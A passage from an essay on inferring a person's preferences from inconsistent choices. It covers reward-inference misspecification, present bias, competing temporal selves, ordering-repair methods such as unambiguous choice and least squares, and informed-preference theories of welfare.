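where γ is the discount factor that the observer assumes and γ* is the person's own. The guarantee weakens quickly as people get more patient. A gap of 0.05 allows about 375 times as much error when the two factors are 0.94 and 0.99 as when they are 0.50 and 0.55. Both factors are exponential, so this formula covers people who are too impatient but not people whose preferences reverse.

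Hong and colleagues also collected demonstrations from ten people playing a spacecraft-landing game. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers inferred the landing pad's location more accurately as they moved their model of the player from a near-optimal one towards one trained to imitate these people. That is reassuring, but they moved directly towards the correct model, and a researcher guessing at someone's bias wouldn't know which changes would do that.

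Hong and colleagues measure error by the distance between the numbers in two reward functions. Skalse and Abate (2024) object to this measure in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. If a cigarette is worth +0.01 to someone and the observer infers −0.01, the numbers are almost equal but lead to opposite advice. Inferring +100 when the true value is +1 counts as a much larger error, but may lead to the same advice. Skalse and Abate instead use a measure that is zero only when two reward functions rank every course of action in the same order. They conclude that, by this measure, very mild errors in the model can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward.

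Some mistakes do more harm than others, so a designer who can't avoid being wrong may at least be able to choose a safer mistake. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) considers a robot that is wrong about which options a person could really choose between. If flashy packaging keeps a shopper from judging a cheaper product on its merits, a robot that doesn't realise this will conclude that she values flashy packaging. In the most extreme case, the robot mistakes her choice for the worst one available and infers nearly the opposite of what she wants.

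Later work shows how much remains uncertain even with a good model of discounting. Cao and colleagues' theory for investors allows almost any pattern of discounting, but their algorithm for learning from data assumes exponential discounting. Skalse and Abate proved that even knowing exactly how someone discounts may not be enough to find the best policy for her. So with a Bayesian method like Evans and colleagues', part of the answer can depend on the prior no matter how many walks the observer sees.

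### Which part of the model is the preference

Evans and colleagues take a person's preference to be U, her utility before discounting, and treat the discounting as a bias. But her behaviour is equally consistent with the discounting being part of what she wants. The model predicts what she does from U, k and α together, and its predictions would be the same if k measured how much she values having things soon. In the invented example, the café has the higher utility, 12 to 3, but one step from D2, the donuts have the higher discounted value for Alice, 3.00 to 2.70.

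Wanting her preferences to be consistent isn't a sufficient reason to choose U either. An observer could also remove the reversals by replacing her hyperbolic discounting with exponential discounting at any fixed rate. At the same spot, she would prefer the café by 8.3 to 3.5 with a discount factor of 0.9 per step, but the donuts by 4.0 to 3.5 with a factor of 0.7. U corresponds to a factor of 1, so an observer who adopts it also decides that she shouldn't care how long she waits.

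Peysakhovich is explicit about his version of this assumption, saying that his model can show whether an intervention makes someone better off provided that system 2's reward is her true utility. An observer who assumed that system 1's reward was her true utility could fit the same model to the same walks and recommend the donut.

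## Whether long-run preferences should override momentary ones

Economists who study present bias often treat the plan a person makes in advance as her real preference. In *Doing It Now or Later* (1999), O'Donoghue and Rabin called this the long-run perspective, meaning what she would wish now, if fully informed, about her own future behaviour. To make it precise, they imagine a period before her first decision, when she gives all later periods equal weight. They explain in *Present Bias* (2015) that judging her welfare this way amounts to setting β, the present-bias weight, to 1.

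Suppose someone has a β of 0.7 and doesn't discount in any other way. A task has a downside of 8 on the day she does it and a benefit of 10 the day after. In advance, both are in the future, so β reduces them equally and she wants to do the task. With β set to 1, the task is worth 10 − 8 = +2. On the day, it is worth −8 + 0.7 × 10 = −1 to her, so she doesn't do it.

The argument for overriding her choice on the day goes like this:

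1. When she chooses in advance, she is free of the pull of immediacy.
2. That pull is not a reason to choose anything.
3. So her advance choices show what she values.
4. So a system that learns from her choices should use β to explain what she does, but drop it when working out what is good for her.

O'Donoghue and Rabin acknowledge that economists have not agreed on a standard of welfare here, though they expect long-run utility to prove the best single one. They advise analysts to check whether their conclusions hold under other standards.

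### What the planner may get wrong

How far in advance she must choose depends on how she discounts, as with the choice between $100 and $110. If present bias mostly affects choices with immediate consequences, as O'Donoghue and Rabin think, a day's notice is enough. A hyperbolic discounter with k = 1 would need at least four days' notice to accept this task.

Choosing in advance also makes it harder to know what the moment will be like. In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) write that some people trust the earlier choice because it doesn't trigger the psychological processes behind lapses of self-control. Others trust the later one because they think people can only properly appreciate a reward in the moment and over-intellectualise it from a distance. Bernheim and Rangel conclude that choices alone can't settle the dispute.

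Suppose the task has a benefit of 10 and a true burden of 11, and she has no present bias, but a day ahead she expects the burden to be only 8. She plans to do the task because she expects a net gain of 2, then refuses on the day because she faces a net loss of 1. Present bias would produce the same choices, but a helper who blamed it here would push her into a task that leaves her worse off.

Experience makes such misjudgements less likely, but some persist. O'Donoghue and Rabin give the example of people who keep buying snacks in small packages, although large ones are cheaper per unit. These people may keep underestimating how hungry they will be at home, even though their choice looks like self-control.

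Even a planner who foresees everything may not choose what she thinks best. In an example from O'Donoghue and Rabin, someone with a β of 0.5 has to write a paper on Friday, Saturday or Sunday, and will miss the sport on television whichever day she writes it.

| Day she writes | Later reward | Value of the sport she misses | Long-run utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friday | 12 | 3 | 9 |
| Saturday | 18 | 8 | 10 |
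| Sunday | 18 | 13 | 5 |

Suppose it is Friday and someone would like to write a paper on Saturday. But she foresees that on Saturday she would put it off until Sunday, so she writes it on Friday. An observer who took this choice as her long-run preference would wrongly conclude that she prefers writing on Friday to writing on Saturday. Her advance choices are a safer guide to her long-run preferences if she can commit herself to any of the options.

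People can also be too strict or too anxious when they plan. Someone worried about money may plan a month without a single evening out, then accept an invitation and be glad she did. If her plan came from anxiety, enforcing it would put that anxiety ahead of what she values.

People sometimes choose more indulgently in advance than they would in the moment. Kivetz and Simonson (2002), in *Self-Control for the Righteous*, study people who find it hard to choose luxuries over necessities or cash in everyday decisions. These people may commit themselves in advance to an indulgence, such as a cruise, because they expect to be too thrifty otherwise. Letting their long-run preferences override their momentary ones would mean favoring the cruise. If we assumed that only immediate pleasure can tempt people, we would misread these choices.

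### Whether immediacy is a reason

George Akerlof's account of procrastination gives some support to the claim that immediacy isn't a reason. He thinks today's burdens are so salient that people give them more weight than their true preferences would. If so, the extra weight on the present is an illusion, and correcting it is like allowing for perspective when judging an object's size.

Bernheim doubts that long-run preferences should always override momentary ones. Someone could equally argue that true happiness comes from living in the moment and that people think too much about the future. Many cultures value living in the moment, and people near death tend to regret having worked too hard and seen too little of their families. He wonders whether economists who favour long-run preferences are successful workaholics who think everyone should be more like them.

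This is a good objection to some plans, but a weaker one to dropping β. Long-run utility already counts the pleasure or pain of the moment in full, including the whole cost of 8 in the example. Dropping β removes only the extra weight the moment gets for being now. Anyone defending that extra weight has to claim that an hour of pleasure matters more today than the same hour will matter tomorrow, when it will be just as immediate. Deathbed regrets don't support this claim, because they too are judgements made from a distance. They suggest that people underrate time with their families when they plan.

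Bernheim and Rangel argue that addictive drugs disrupt the brain system that learns which cues predict rewards, causing it to exaggerate the connection. This is evidence that choices made near such cues are mistaken. But Bernheim doesn't think this evidence about addiction justifies siding with the planner whenever preferences reverse.

Glen Whitman and Mario Rizzo, in *The Problematic Welfare Standards of Behavioral Paternalism* (2015), object that a conflict between someone's short-run and long-run discounting doesn't show which is mistaken, since she could also become consistent by being impatient about everything. But if she gave each day only 0.7 times the weight of the day before, a reward a week away would count for about 8 per cent of its value, and one a month away for almost nothing. Hardly anyone would endorse discounting the future that steeply, which rules out using the short-run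 rate everywhere, though not a compromise between the two rates.

*Which side are you on?* (2006), by Daniel Read, the psychologist who ran the snack experiment with van Leeuwen, presents self-command as a question of ethics. If immediacy distorts a person's beliefs about a task, evidence could show that. But if she sees the task's drawbacks and benefits accurately and still gives today more weight, calling this an error is a judgement about how she should live.

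Holding a smoker to her plan not to smoke is easier to defend if she still thinks, as she lights up, that she shouldn't. This is true of the akratic smoker, who acts against her own judgement. The present-biased smoker thinks at that moment that smoking is the better choice, so a helper would have to overrule her judgement to hold her to the plan.

### Requiring every temporal self to agree

An observer can avoid taking sides by treating the person at each time as a separate self and counting an option as better only if every self with something at stake prefers it. Economists call this the Pareto criterion when they apply it to different people. The table shows how the task and two variations each compare with doing nothing by this criterion, assuming that each self ignores whatever is already past.

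| Self | The task once | The task on two days running | The task once, with 4 of the 10 paid on the day |
|---|---|---|---|
| The day before | +1.4 | +2.8 | +1.4 |
| First day | −1 | +0.4 | +0.2 |
| Second day | +10 | +9 | +6 |
| Third day | No stake | +10 | No stake |

The planner applies her β of 0.7 to the single task's long-run value of +2, so she values it at +1.4 and prefers doing it. The self who has to do it prefers not to, so the test ranks neither option above the other.

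The second-day self has to live with the result, and she strongly favours the task. But she ignores the burden on her earlier self, and would be just as pleased with a benefit of 10 if that burden had been 100, so her approval alone can't show that the task was worthwhile.

The two variations can be resolved. In one, the choice is between doing the task on both days and never doing it. Even the first-day self prefers doing it on both days, because she cares about the second day's gain, though on the second day she would still rather stop after one. The other variation moves part of the payoff forward to compensate the self who does the work. Rasmusen (2012) applies the same idea to smoking, and notes that such a deal depends on whether the future self has enough income to compensate the present one and whether the present self would accept.

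Some ordinary procrastination is also a mistake by the standard of unanimity. In another example from O'Donoghue and Rabin, someone must write a report on one of four Saturdays and miss that week's film. The films are worth 3, 5, 8 and 13 to him, in that order, and his β is 0.5. If he is naive, he puts the report off until the last Saturday and misses the best film. On each of the four Saturdays, he would rather have missed the first film than the last. A helper could therefore urge him to write the report on the first Saturday instead of the last without deciding which of his selves to trust.

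If he is sophisticated, he writes the report on the second Saturday. By the long-run standard, he should have written it a week earlier, for a loss of 3 instead of 5. But on the first Saturday he prefers to wait, because he counts a loss of 5 next week as only 2.5. Since his selves disagree about which Saturday is better, a standard that requires unanimity can't rank the two.

O'Donoghue and Rabin think it is too demanding to require that all of a person's selves at different times agree, because one self can block a change that nearly all the others want. Outvoting that self is also a problem, since she may be the only one the change hurts. The size of the majority also depends on whether the observer divides a life into days or hours.

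Bernheim and Rangel point out that if each self cares only about the present and future, saving all consumption for the last period of life always passes the test, because no other plan is better for every self. Any other plan takes something from the last self, who gets no benefit from what her earlier selves enjoyed. This holds even when β is 1 and the person is perfectly consistent. Bernheim considers the assumption that selves ignore the past arbitrary and probably false, because people value their past experiences. The verdicts in the table would stay the same if later selves counted past costs and benefits in full, but verdicts in other cases might change.

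### A person who stands by each choice

Robert Sugden rejects the idea that the observer has to find the right self. Thoma (2021), in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, describes Sugden's complaint that many behavioural economists imagine a rational agent inside each person, surrounded by a psychological shell that distorts her preferences. The long-run standard fits this description if β, the present-bias parameter, is treated as part of the shell.

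Thoma adds that if such hidden preferences are meant to be real mental states, it is implausible that people generally have them. If they are only what a person would want under better conditions, they may not reflect her own view of her interests. This dilemma applies less to the planner's preference, because the person actually holds it the day before, though she may no longer hold it when the helper overrides her.

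In *The Community of Advantage* (2018), Sugden proposes thinking of a person as a continuing whole made up of her selves at different times. She treats each choice as her own when she makes it. If she wanted to do the task yesterday but doesn't today, she can accept both preferences as hers without calling either a mistake or asking anyone to correct her. She has reason to want the opportunity to act on whatever she prefers at the time, which is the basis of Sugden's opportunity criterion.

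This may describe many people well, since most will pay little or nothing to restrict their later choices. It is harder to apply to a smoker who pays a friend on Monday to lock up her cigarettes and asks for the key on Tuesday. The friend has to go against one of those choices. The smoker made both freely, so knowing that they are hers doesn't settle which one the friend should follow. Sugden's account also gives a helper no way to decide what to buy for her when she isn't there to choose.

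### Weighing the selves against one another

Richard Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) offers a compromise in which a person takes a weighted average of the utilities of her past, present and future selves. Pettigrew is mainly interested in decisions such as choosing a career, where a person's values may change over many years.

For the task, suppose the planner's view gets a weight of w and the view on the day gets the rest. The average is

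w × 2 + (1 − w) × (−1) = 3w − 1,

so she should do the task if the planner's weight is more than one third. With equal weights, the average is +0.5. If the task cost 9 instead of 8, the two values would be +1 and −2, and with equal weights she should refuse, although the long-run standard would still favour doing it.

This calculation assumes that the two selves' utilities are on the same scale. If the planner's value is +1.4, as in the table, instead of +2, her weight has to be more than about 42 per cent. Adding the second-day self to the average would count the payoff of 10 twice, because the planner's value already includes it.

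The weights also need a justification. Pettigrew allows a self's weight to depend on how closely it is connected to the deciding self, for example through shared memories and values. He takes this idea from Derek Parfit. He also thinks past selves can earn some weight through the sacrifices they made. Both ideas make sense for someone deciding whether to leave a career she spent her youth preparing for. They help less with the task, because yesterday's planner and today's worker share almost all their memories and values, and the planner hasn't sacrificed anything yet.

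Letting the person set the weights herself could bring the inconsistency back, because she might favour her long-run preferences when planning and her momentary ones when she has to do the work.

For a system that learns her preferences, choosing the weights amounts to choosing a new β. On the first scale, equal weights have the same effect as a β of 0.85, halfway between her own 0.7 and the long-run standard of 1. Although the system can infer from her choices that her β is 0.7, it can't infer from them how far to raise it.

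## Finding a consistent ordering in the choice data

An observer needs a view about what is good for a person to decide how much weight to give her plans relative to her later choices. Some economists try to avoid relying on such a view by using only the record of her choices. They look for a full or partial ordering of her options that they can infer from these choices even though some conflict. Some keep only the comparisons on which her choices never conflict, or sort the conflicting choices by circumstance or motive. Others look for the ordering that comes closest to fitting all her choices.

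Suppose a person chooses A over B three times, B over C twice, and C over A once, and never makes the opposite choice for any pair. These choices form a cycle, so no ordering fits all of them.

### Keeping only unambiguous choices

Bernheim and Rangel rank x above y if the person never chooses y when x is available. They call this the unambiguous choice relation and write it xP*y. If her choices are fully consistent, P* is the same as ordinary revealed preference. If she has chosen each option when she could have had the other, P* leaves the two unranked.

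Bernheim argues that P* is the only sensible way to judge welfare from choices. He sets three requirements for any relation "better than":

- It has no cycles.
- If she never chooses y when x is available, x is better than y.
- If she chooses y from a set of options, nothing else in the set is better than y.

The third requirement applies only after the observer has removed every choice he can show to be a mistake. The second requirement means that the relation must include every ranking in P*. Suppose it also ranked some x above some y, where P* leaves the pair unranked. Then the person must have chosen y at least once when x was available. The third requirement rules that ranking out, so P* is the only candidate.

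P* has no cycles if the observer knows what she would choose from every set of options. In the three-option example, he still needs to see what she picks when A, B and C are all available. If she picks A, she has chosen A when she could have had C, so C no longer ranks above A. A still ranks above B and B above C, but neither A nor C ranks above the other. If she picks C instead, C ranks above A and A above B, but neither B nor C ranks above the other.

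P* is also sensitive to rare exceptions. If she chooses A over B 99 times and B over A once, P* doesn't rank them unless the observer can show that the exception was a mistake.

### Sorting choices by frame or motive

Yuval Salant and Ariel Rubinstein record each choice together with its frame, a feature of the situation that affects what a person chooses but that the observer treats as irrelevant to her good. For example, the order of names on a ballot is a frame, and voters tend to favour the names at the top. A person's choices may be consistent within each frame even if they conflict across frames. If the observer knows how the frame affects her choices, he can sometimes still infer her preferences. If he knows that she reads down a list and takes the first acceptable item, and she takes the third, he can infer that she found the first two unacceptable.

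Gil Kalai, Ariel Rubinstein and Ran Spiegler explain inconsistent choices with several orderings. Each choice must be the best option on the menu according to at least one ordering. Suppose a person chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, and picks A when all three are available. The ordering A, B, C explains every choice except C over A, and the ordering C, B, A explains that one.

But an observer can always explain a person's choices with multiple orderings. With n options, he can write down n orderings, each with a different option at the top, and any choice she makes will be best according to one of them. Kalai and his co-authors prove that n − 1 orderings are always enough. They also prove that the share of possible choice patterns that fewer than n − 1 orderings can explain approaches zero as the number of options grows.

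Paola Manzini and Marco Mariotti assume that a person applies her motives in a fixed order. The first motive removes some options and the second picks from the rest. Suppose price comes first and removes C whenever B is available, and taste then puts A above B and C above A. This reproduces the cycle, and when all three options are available she picks A. Choices can refute this model because it requires, for example, that someone who picks A over B and A over C also picks A from all three.

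Choices don't always show which motive explains which choice, though. Price could also be the reason she picks A over B, with taste explaining only why she picks C over A, and the predictions would be the same. Even people who agree on the model can disagree about welfare. Bernheim imagines a rule under which people choose the option with the highest s among those whose u passes a threshold. Norman thinks u measures how good an option is and s how noticeable it is, while Norma thinks it is the other way round. Their daughter Felicity thinks u and s are two conflicting preferences.

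Jerry Green and Daniel Hojman treat a person's choice as a compromise among rankings that she holds simultaneously, as if each ranking had received votes. Suppose there are 12 votes: 5 for the ranking A, B, C, 4 for C, A, B and 3 for B, C, A. A beats B by 9 votes to 3, B beats C by 8 to 4, and C beats A by 7 to 5. The margins are 6, 4 and 2, the same proportions as in her record, so majority voting reproduces the cycle. A rule that gives 2 points to the first option on each vote and 1 to the second breaks the cycle, because A gets 14 points while B and C get 11 each.

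### Finding the closest ordering

One way to get a single ordering is to change as few comparisons as possible. niplav, who writes on the forum LessWrong, draws preferences as arrows between options and counts how many arrows an observer would have to add or remove to produce a complete ordering. Reversing any one arrow in the cycle is enough, so the orderings A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B are equally close, and each option comes first in one of them and last in another.

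The observer can break this tie by using the margins. The weakest comparison is C over A, with a margin of 1. Deleting it leaves the ordering A, B, C.

Jose Apesteguia and Miguel Ballester get the same ordering with their swaps index. For each choice, they count the options on the menu that a candidate ordering ranks above the option she chose. They add up these counts and select the ordering with the lowest total. The total for A, B, C is 1, because she once passed over A for C. The total for C, A, B is 2, and the total for every other ordering is at least 3.

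When every menu has two options, the swaps index counts the choices that an ordering contradicts. With larger menus, a single contradicted choice can add more than 1 to the score. Suppose someone twice picks D from a menu of A, B, C and D, but rejects D once for each of the others when offered only the two. An observer who wants to discard as few choices as possible will discard the two from the full menu and rank D last. That ordering scores 6 on the swaps index, because she twice passed over three options ranked above D. Ranking D first scores only 3, so the swaps index favors putting D at the top.

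Apesteguia and Ballester prove that their method recovers a person's true ordering from enough data if, on every menu, she is more likely to choose a better option than a worse one. This assumption is weaker than Boltzmann-rational choice, but it still excludes a bias that usually makes her choose the worse option.

A further method gives each option a score and makes the differences between scores match the margins as closely as possible. For the cycle, the observer minimises

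(s_A − s_B − 3)² + (s_B − s_C − 2)² + (s_C − s_A − 1)².

If the scores add up to zero, each option's score is the sum of its margins divided by 3:

- A: (3 − 1)/3 = 2/3
- B: (2 − 3)/3 = −1/3
- C: (1 − 2)/3 = −1/3

A comes first, but B and C tie, although she chose B over C both times. The direct comparison puts B ahead of C by 2, but C beat A by 1 and A beat B by 3, which indirectly puts C ahead of B by 4. Least squares gives the direct comparison twice the weight of the indirect one, so the two cancel out. If B had beaten C by 1.5 instead of 2, C would have come second, though deleting the weakest comparison (C over A) would still have put B second.

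This calculation is the basis of Hodge decomposition, which separates the margins into a part that scores can explain and a part made up of cycles.

| Comparison | Observed margin | Explained by the scores | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| B over C | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| C over A | 1 | −1 | 2 |

The remainder is a pure cycle in which each option beats the next by 2. It accounts for 12 of the 14 units in the record's sum of squares, so an observer who reported only the scores would hide how little of her behaviour they explain.

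niplav compares the fewest-changes method with least squares on other grounds. No known algorithm finds the fewest changes quickly for every large set of options, whereas the time needed for least squares grows only with the cube of the number of options. Least squares also returns one set of scores, though with ties, while the fewest-changes method can return many orderings. If there are no comparisons at all, every possible ordering is equally close.

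A person might also have consistent preferences among fruits and among dairy products but not among foods in general. Ideally, a repair would leave the consistent parts unchanged, but neither method always does. In niplav's tests on small sets of options, the fewest-changes method preserved these parts more often on average.

Deleting the weakest comparison treats one small win as an error and the other two as sound, while least squares spreads the error equally over all three. The record doesn't show which method is right, and which is more reasonable depends on how the inconsistency arose.

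### Dessert at the till

Suppose a diner eats lunch in a canteen 20 times. Dessert is next to the till for 12 of those lunches and out of reach for the other 8. She takes it whenever it is next to the till and never when it is out of reach.

P* doesn't rank dessert against no dessert, because she chose each when the other was available. If the observer knows what she would pay, P* can still rank buying the dessert against not buying it at some prices. Suppose she would pay up to $4 for the dessert at the till and up to $1 when it is out of reach. She is unambiguously better off buying it at 50 cents and not buying it at $5. Between $1 and $4, her choices conflict.

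An observer who sorts her choices by frame gets two consistent orderings, one for each position of the dessert. To choose a single ordering, he has to decide in which position her choices reflect what she values. Kalai et al.'s method assumes one choice per menu, so he has to include the dessert's position in the description of the menu before he can use it. The method then gives him the same two orderings.

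Models with several motives can explain the difference. Suppose her taste for dessert has a weight of 3, her concern for her health 2, and her dislike of walking back across the canteen 2. When the dessert is at the till, only taste and health matter, so she takes it, by 3 to 2. When it is out of reach, her dislike of walking also counts against it, so she goes without, by 4 to 3. In a model that applies motives in sequence, the observer could instead suppose that her dislike of walking rules out the dessert before her taste plays any part.

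If either story is true, she may not be inconsistent. She might think a dessert is worth having but not worth the walk, in which case she would be pleased if a helper brought her one. But her 20 choices fit equally well with the explanation that she would rather skip dessert and is tempted when she sees it close up.

The closest-ordering methods rank dessert first, because that contradicts 8 choices, while ranking it last contradicts 12. Least squares also ranks it first, because the net margin is 4 in its favour. But if the canteen had put the dessert out of reach for 12 lunches instead of 8, all of these methods would have ranked it last. As with the pooled choices between cake and fruit, the result depends on how often each situation occurred. Here the canteen manager decides how often, and he might also be the person asking where to put the dessert. Apesteguia and Ballester's proof doesn't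 help, because she always takes the worse option in one of the two positions, whichever option that is.

### Deciding which choices to discard

In *Welfare Notions for Soft Paternalism*, Grüne-Yanoff (2009) considers soft paternalists, who want to steer people towards better choices without forbidding anything, for example by moving the dessert. They accept the internalist intuition that something can be good for a person only if she can care about it. So they need an account of her good that starts from her own concerns, even though her choices conflict.

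Grüne-Yanoff reviews several accounts of welfare and argues that they fail to reconcile this intuition with the evidence on how people behave.

The repair methods don't settle the diner's case either. P* leaves dessert unranked at the prices where the canteen needs guidance. Models with multiple orderings or competing motives describe her conflict but don't determine which side a helper should take. Sorting her choices by frame produces a single ordering only if the observer has some other reason to discard the choices made in one of the frames.

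The closest-ordering methods overrule choices according to a numerical criterion, such as the smallest number of contradictions. This makes sense if errors are rarer than sound choices, but we can't tell from the diner's record whether they are.

Bernheim's criterion for mistakes doesn't rely on counting. He calls a choice a mistake only if the person misunderstands her options or their consequences in a way that conflicts with the information available to her, and would have chosen another available option without the misunderstanding. This definition is meant to avoid the circular reasoning in which economists define mistakes as choices that go against true preferences, then infer true preferences from the choices that aren't mistakes.

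His clearest case is an American in London who looks left and steps in front of a bus. Looking the wrong way is evidence of a misunderstanding, as is saying afterwards, "I thought it was safe to cross." If the American waits when he looks both ways, the observer can discard his earlier choice to step out without any theory of what makes a life go well.

The same test works for less obvious cases. Bernheim describes an investor who can buy either of two assets. One is a $10 investment that grows by 6 per cent a day, compounded for 15 days, and the other pays $24 after 15 days. They are worth almost the same, so an investor who will pay more for one is responding to the description. Bernheim doesn't take this as proof of a mistake, because the descriptions might draw the investor's attention to different things he cares about. But if he also fails a test on compound interest, the observer has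 grounds to discard his valuation of the first asset and keep the second.

Bernheim applies this standard strictly. Chetty, Looney and Kroft found that shoppers buy less when shelf prices include sales tax, and treated purchases made when shelf prices exclude it as mistaken. Bernheim points out that shoppers in their own survey knew about the tax. To show a mistake, the study would also need evidence that shoppers didn't think of the tax while buying.

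The test would settle some versions of the diner's case. If she doesn't notice the dessert when it is out of reach, and says she would have taken it, the observer can discard those 8 choices. If she takes it at the till only because she wrongly thinks it is included in the price of lunch, he can discard the other 12. But if she sees the dessert and understands what she is choosing in both positions, he can't discard either set, and P* still doesn't rank dessert against no dessert.

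Bernheim, who doubts that people have a ready-made preference ordering, accepts this result. There may be no further fact about which option the diner prefers, and if there isn't, it is better to say so than to invent an answer.

He also shows that conflicting choices can still support a useful conclusion. With Fradkin and Popov, he studied the default contribution rates that American employers set for pension plans. Many workers stay with the default, as if changing it were extremely burdensome, but most explanations of this behaviour imply that the burden would look small in another frame. The choice of frame had surprisingly little effect on which default was best, because the economists subtracted the burden only for workers who changed their contribution, and for most of these workers it appears small in either frame.

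Bernheim has a good answer to the charge that any rule for discarding choices must be arbitrary. His rule comes from outside the choice data, but it depends on what the person understood, which an observer can investigate. He has less of an answer to the complaint that P* gives no ranking where a helper needs one. The rule also assumes that the dessert's position doesn't matter to her in itself. Bernheim recommends treating the circumstances of a choice as irrelevant to welfare unless they affect what the person gets, partly because an observer otherwise couldn't use her choices to choose for her. That is a practical reason for the assumption, but it doesn't show that she would agree with it.

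### The values behind each method

Assumptions of this kind are the subject of Lecouteux and Mitrouchev (2026), in *Inferring welfare from inconsistent choices*. They argue that economists have to rely on values to get from conflicting choices to welfare, and should say which ones. They define three:

- **Normative individualism:** x can be better for a person than y only if she would choose x over y in at least one context. If she would choose x in every context, x is better for her.
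- **Normative context-independence:** what is better for her is the same in every context.
- **Consumer sovereignty:** in each context, whatever she chooses is better for her.

When a person's choices don't vary with context, consumer sovereignty implies both context-independence and normative individualism, so economists using the standard theory never had to choose between the three values. These values conflict for the diner. Consumer sovereignty implies that dessert is better for her when it is at the till and worse for her when it is out of reach. Context-independence requires the same ranking in both places. Normative individualism permits either ranking, because she chooses each option in some context.

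Lecouteux and Mitrouchev use these values to compare existing approaches.

| Approach | Individualism | Context-independence | Consumer sovereignty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bernheim and Rangel's unambiguous choices | Yes | Yes, within the choices they keep | Yes, within the choices they keep |
| Satisfying the preferences she would have without biases | Intended, but unlikely in practice | Yes | No |
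| Estimating her preferences in simple laboratory tasks | Yes | Yes | No |
| Sugden's opportunity criterion | Yes | No | Yes |
| Adding up pleasure and pain from moment to moment | Doubtful | No | No |

The closest-ordering methods assume context-independence and reject consumer sovereignty. They produce one ordering for all contexts and treat every choice that contradicts it as an error.

Lecouteux and Mitrouchev also compare combining one person's choices across contexts with combining the votes of different people. Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more options, no voting rule can meet a short list of reasonable conditions for every possible set of rankings. One condition is that the result for two options should depend only on how people rank those two. Least squares violates the corresponding condition for one person, since B and C tie only because of how each did against A. Another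 is that no single voter should always decide the result, and an observer who always trusts the same frame violates its counterpart. P* avoids the problem by leaving some options unranked.

Their own proposal keeps normative individualism but replaces consumer sovereignty with a weaker value, consumer autonomy. An observer should treat a person's choice as showing what is better for her only if she knows about every irrelevant feature of the context that influences it. For example, a voter might favour a politician, Smith, because he constantly sees Smith on social media, without realising that this affects his vote. By this standard, his vote doesn't yet show that Smith is the better candidate for him.

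A person must know what is influencing her choice to choose autonomously, but knowing isn't enough, because someone who knows that a craving controls her and wishes it didn't still isn't autonomous. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev add that she should accept the influence, though their formal framework doesn't cover this condition. They suggest helping people compare how they see a choice in different contexts, instead of calculating what they would want without any biases.

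For the diner, this would mean telling her about the pattern. She might reply that she enjoys dessert when it's there and doesn't miss it otherwise. The observer could then accept both choices without giving dessert a single fixed ranking. If she says she wishes she could walk past it, he has learned something he couldn't have learned from her 20 lunches. He still has to decide whether to trust what she says or what she does at the till.

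Consumer autonomy also leaves the observer to decide which influences are irrelevant. In the voting example, Smith increased his visibility by organising supporters to promote him online. An economist may think this manipulation should count against him, but the voter might regard it as an acceptable campaign tactic. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev acknowledge that the theorist chooses the list of relevant features and that the person might not agree with it.

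## Preferences corrected for ignorance and error

Telling the diner about the pattern in her choices might change what she wants. Some philosophers and economists go further and ask what a person would want if she knew every relevant fact and reasoned without mistakes. An observer could then infer her values from those preferences instead of from her conflicting choices.

### What a fully informed person would want

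*Full-Information Theories of Individual Good* (Loeb, 1995) gives simple cases in which information improves a desire. A thirsty man wants to drink from a glass but would stop wanting to if he learned that it held poison. Someone who wants to see a man hanged loses the desire on learning that the man is the defence attorney and not the accused.

The economist John Harsanyi generalized this idea. He defined a person's true preferences as those she would have if she had all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care and were in the state of mind most conducive to rational choice. Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, notes that Harsanyi also wanted to exclude antisocial preferences, such as sadism and envy. This is a separate, moral restriction, since a well-informed person may still be sadistic.

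In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), the philosopher Richard Brandt described a process instead of an ideal condition. A person repeatedly and vividly brings the relevant facts to mind, which Brandt called cognitive psychotherapy. He considered a desire rational if it would survive this process. Suppose a smoker pictured diseased lungs every time she reached for a cigarette. By Brandt's test, her craving is irrational if it would fade and rational if it would persist, even if she wishes she didn't have it.

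What an informed person wants for herself may be a poor guide for someone less informed. In Thoma's example, a person who already had all publicly available information would have no more desire to read and learn, but that doesn't show that reading is pointless for her now. Peter Railton addresses this problem by asking what the informed person would want her actual, uninformed self to pursue. The informed person then acts as what Norlin (1995) calls an "Ideal Advisor".

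### Whether one adviser could know every life

The adviser would need what Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, describes as a bird's-eye view of all the lives a person could lead, including how each would look to her while she was leading it. Rosati doubts that any one person could have this view:

1. To compare the lives, the adviser must appreciate what each is like for the person living it.
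2. What a life is like depends partly on that person's character and outlook, including what she doesn't know.
3. Some of these outlooks exclude one another.
4. So no single adviser could appreciate all the lives.

Suppose a woman could stay in the village where she was born, content because she has never wanted anything else, or move to a city and come to love its variety. An adviser who remembers the city can't see the village as the contented villager does. The adviser could forget the city first, but she would have to recover her memories to compare the two lives, and she would then lose the villager's outlook. Murphy (1999) quotes a similar objection from David Sobel, who thinks the limitations that full information would remove help shape our capacity to value things.

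This is a serious problem for choices between whole ways of life. It matters less for lunch, because most people have eaten plenty of both cake and fruit, but the adviser still has to judge from some state of mind. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) describes a further result from Read and van Leeuwen's research on snacks. Workers choosing a snack for a fixed time a week later were more likely to pick an unhealthy one if they chose in the late afternoon, when most were presumably hungrier, than if they chose after lunch. Harsanyi's account doesn't settle whether people choose snacks more rationally when hungry or when full.

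### Why the actual person should accept the verdict

Grüne-Yanoff argues that even if such an adviser could exist, the actual person might have no reason to accept her verdicts. The argument relies on the internalist intuition, which ties a person's good to what she can care about. Learning everything and reasoning perfectly could change her character, and with it what she can care about. The informed self might then recommend something that the actual person can't care about and so can't be good for her. Loeb similarly thinks that a person's informed counterpart could be so different from him that it is hard to see why even what the counterpart wants for him should bear on his good.

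Sarch (2010) rejects the internalist premise and argues that none of Rosati's five arguments for it succeeds. An observer who agrees can avoid this objection but loses a reason for starting from the person's own preferences.

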